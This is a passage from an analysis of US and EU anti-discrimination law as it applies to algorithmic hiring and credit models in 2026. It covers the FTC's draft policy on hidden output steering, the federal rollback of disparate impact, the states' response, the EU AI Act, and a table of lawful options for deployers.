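The FTC (2026) published its draft policy statement on 1 July, well after the order's March deadline. It relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC reasons that AI companies lead people to expect the best answer their systems can give, so a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers outputs towards another goal. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes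 one of the draft's examples, in which a developer trains a model to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception under the draft, because they come from the limits of the technology. Users can also ask for inaccurate output, such as fiction. A company may avoid liability by telling users about its other goals, but Arnold & Porter explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

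Obeying a state law would not be a defence against a charge of deception. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that the FTC sees no relevant difference between Colorado's revised law and the original. But the revised law has no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and according to Tech Policy Press it measures bias by existing federal and state civil rights laws. If a company that complies with it can still be charged with deception, so might a company that complies with any state's disparate impact law.

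Twenty-one attorneys general object, in a comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), that companies have no neutral output to depart from. Developers choose the training data, adjust the model and give it instructions, and any of these choices can introduce bias. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, similarly argues that the draft misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

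The American care-management algorithm illustrates the objection. Its manufacturer first trained it to predict cost, then tried an index that included health. Neither version is the unaltered one, because the manufacturer had to choose an outcome before training either. Someone who thinks cost is the right outcome could call the second version a distortion, while someone trying to find the sickest patients would call it more accurate.

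The objection is weaker once a developer has told customers what a score means. Suppose it promises employers an estimate of each applicant's chance of success, then secretly adds ten points for one group. The promised estimate is a definite baseline, so the altered scores mislead the employers. US employment offices made similar undisclosed score adjustments in the 1980s. The FTC's theory is more convincing for hidden adjustments like these than for a developer's choice of outcome or training data.

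The attorneys general add that customers expect a product to comply with the law. They cite iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software had automatically rejected older applicants. They argue that selling a screening tool as lawful could be deceptive if the tool rejects qualified people because of a protected trait.

The attorneys general also deny that the FTC can override state law with a policy statement. In the draft, the FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but says that the Act displaces state laws that conflict with it. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide whether it does. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the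 commission does not appear to have issued a final version since.

### The federal position on employment

In April 2025 Executive Order 14281 made disparate impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in a memo of 9 June 2026 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will take race into account to protect themselves. It wants disparate impact used only to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three limits on claims.

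The first limit concerns business necessity. The Office would presume that tests, background checks and similar requirements are job related, and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". Under that standard, the hiring firm could probably defend its score by pointing to the supervisors' ratings, even if those ratings were doubtful. This would remove most of the protection that *Albemarle* gave against poor measures of performance.

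The second would require applicants to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. The third requires them to identify an alternative that works equally well and costs no more. Model Y might qualify. Model Z would not, because it is one percentage point less accurate than the firm's model, and neither would the fairer Upstart models with higher measured error.

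The Office also argues that a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the firm adopts Model Y because the gap is smaller, rejected applicants from group A could use this argument to claim disparate treatment. If it refuses, applicants from group B may have a disparate impact claim. The passage in *Ricci* on designing fair tests gives the firm some protection, but it doesn't define how far a firm may go in choosing between finished models based on their effects.

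Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders. They point out that Title VII has always banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, a phrase that does not mention motive. They also object that the memo relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about electoral districts. They warn that without disparate impact law, employers would have little legal reason to check whether automated hiring tools create unjustified barriers.

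*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with the memo, since Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk that it had. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make the finding doubtful, but the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on them. It held that a requirement that excludes people for no job-related reason is unlawful even if the employer meant well.

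The memo guides federal agencies. It does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell stresses, and applicants can still sue. The EEOC has nonetheless begun to dismantle its own guidance:

- On 30 June 2026 it withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action.
- On 21 July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Employers have filed them since 1966.
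- In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports.
- Also in October, it sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

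### The federal position on credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed a binding rule, Regulation B, as well as its guidance. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since 1977 it had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, meaning disparate impact. A final rule published on 22 April 2026 removed that test, effective 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The rule also placed new limits on special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

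Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act covers disparate impact. A lender that stops searching for fairer models because of the new rule could therefore still lose a lawsuit over home loans.

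### The states' reply

On 17 September 2026, fourteen attorneys general responded to the federal government in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They call disparate impact liability a longstanding and constitutional tool, and say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new duties, but in practice it means organisations in those states should expect enforcement even where federal agencies have withdrawn. Colorado's attorney general, who had joined the comment on the FTC draft, is not among the fourteen.

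Massachusetts had already settled with the student loan company Earnest in July 2025, after accusing it of using a discriminatory model to screen applicants. One of the state's complaints was that the model used the default rate among students from an applicant's college. That rate may help predict repayment, but a lender that uses it is judging applicants by other people's records.

### The European Union

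Indirect discrimination is the EU legal term for disparate impact. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives apply the same test to sex and, in employment, to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Claimants don't have to prove intent. Once they present facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to disprove it.

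"Necessary" is a stricter standard than the one in the US memo. If the hiring firm could use Model Y without losing any accuracy, it would struggle to show that it needed Model X. It would also have to explain why its score measured good work, because it is hard to show that a practice is appropriate if the underlying ratings are unreliable. Wachter and colleagues read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, which would strengthen this duty.

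EU law also restricts treating people differently by group, even when the statistics behind it are accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of reliable statistics. EU law allows positive action within narrow limits. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a rule that preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, provided that the employer still considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred less qualified candidates. A lower threshold for one group looks more like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, since it automatically favours people with lower scores.

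The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 10, the developer of such a system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's purpose. Because the standard depends on the system's purpose, it could cover label bias, as when a developer uses accurate insurance claims to measure illness. The Act does not prescribe calibration, error-rate balance or any other specific fairness test.

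EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other traits, which makes it harder to test for bias related to them. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other organisations, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex, age and nationality are not specially protected categories, so developers can test for bias related to those traits under the ordinary data protection rules.

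Deployers have lighter duties. They must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. Public bodies and lenders must also assess how certain systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. A city that builds a system for its own use, as Amsterdam did, can have the duties of both developer and deployer.

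The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The equality directives and data protection law apply in the meantime.

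### What a deployer can do

| Action | US employer | US lender | EU deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure gaps between groups | Lawful | Lawful, but often only with estimates of race, because lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages | Lawful, with strict limits on data such as ethnic origin |
| Retrain on a better outcome measure and treat everyone alike | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
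| Choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Supported by *Ricci* at the design stage, but open to challenge under the 2026 memo's reasoning | Probably lawful if the model ignores group, with a similar risk of challenge | Lawful, and refusing may be indirect discrimination |
| Set separate thresholds by race or sex | Unlawful in almost all cases | Generally unlawful | Generally unlawful |
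| Keep an accurate score that has a large gap | Lawful if job related and no equally effective alternative exists | No longer restricted by Regulation B, but still open to challenge under housing and state law | Lawful only if appropriate and necessary |

In Colorado, from January 2027, a deployer must also give the notices and offer the human review that SB 26-189 requires.

An employer that uses one hiring system in both the United States and the EU has the most legal freedom when it changes what the system predicts. If it finds that supervisors' ratings understate one group's work, it can collect better measures for all its recruits and retrain the model on them. It can then answer a claim of unequal effects by showing that the score measures good work, and a claim of unequal treatment by showing that it applied the same score and threshold to everyone. It should keep a record of how it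 found the fault and chose the new measure, because in both places it may have to prove that a practice with unequal effects is justified.

If the better measure still shows a large difference between groups, a US employer may keep a job-related score unless someone identifies an equally effective alternative, and an EU employer may keep it if no less harmful means would serve its purpose. Neither may generally set a lower threshold for one group to close the remaining gap, even if earlier discrimination caused it. Both can pay for training or recruit from more places, which changes who applies and how well prepared they are.
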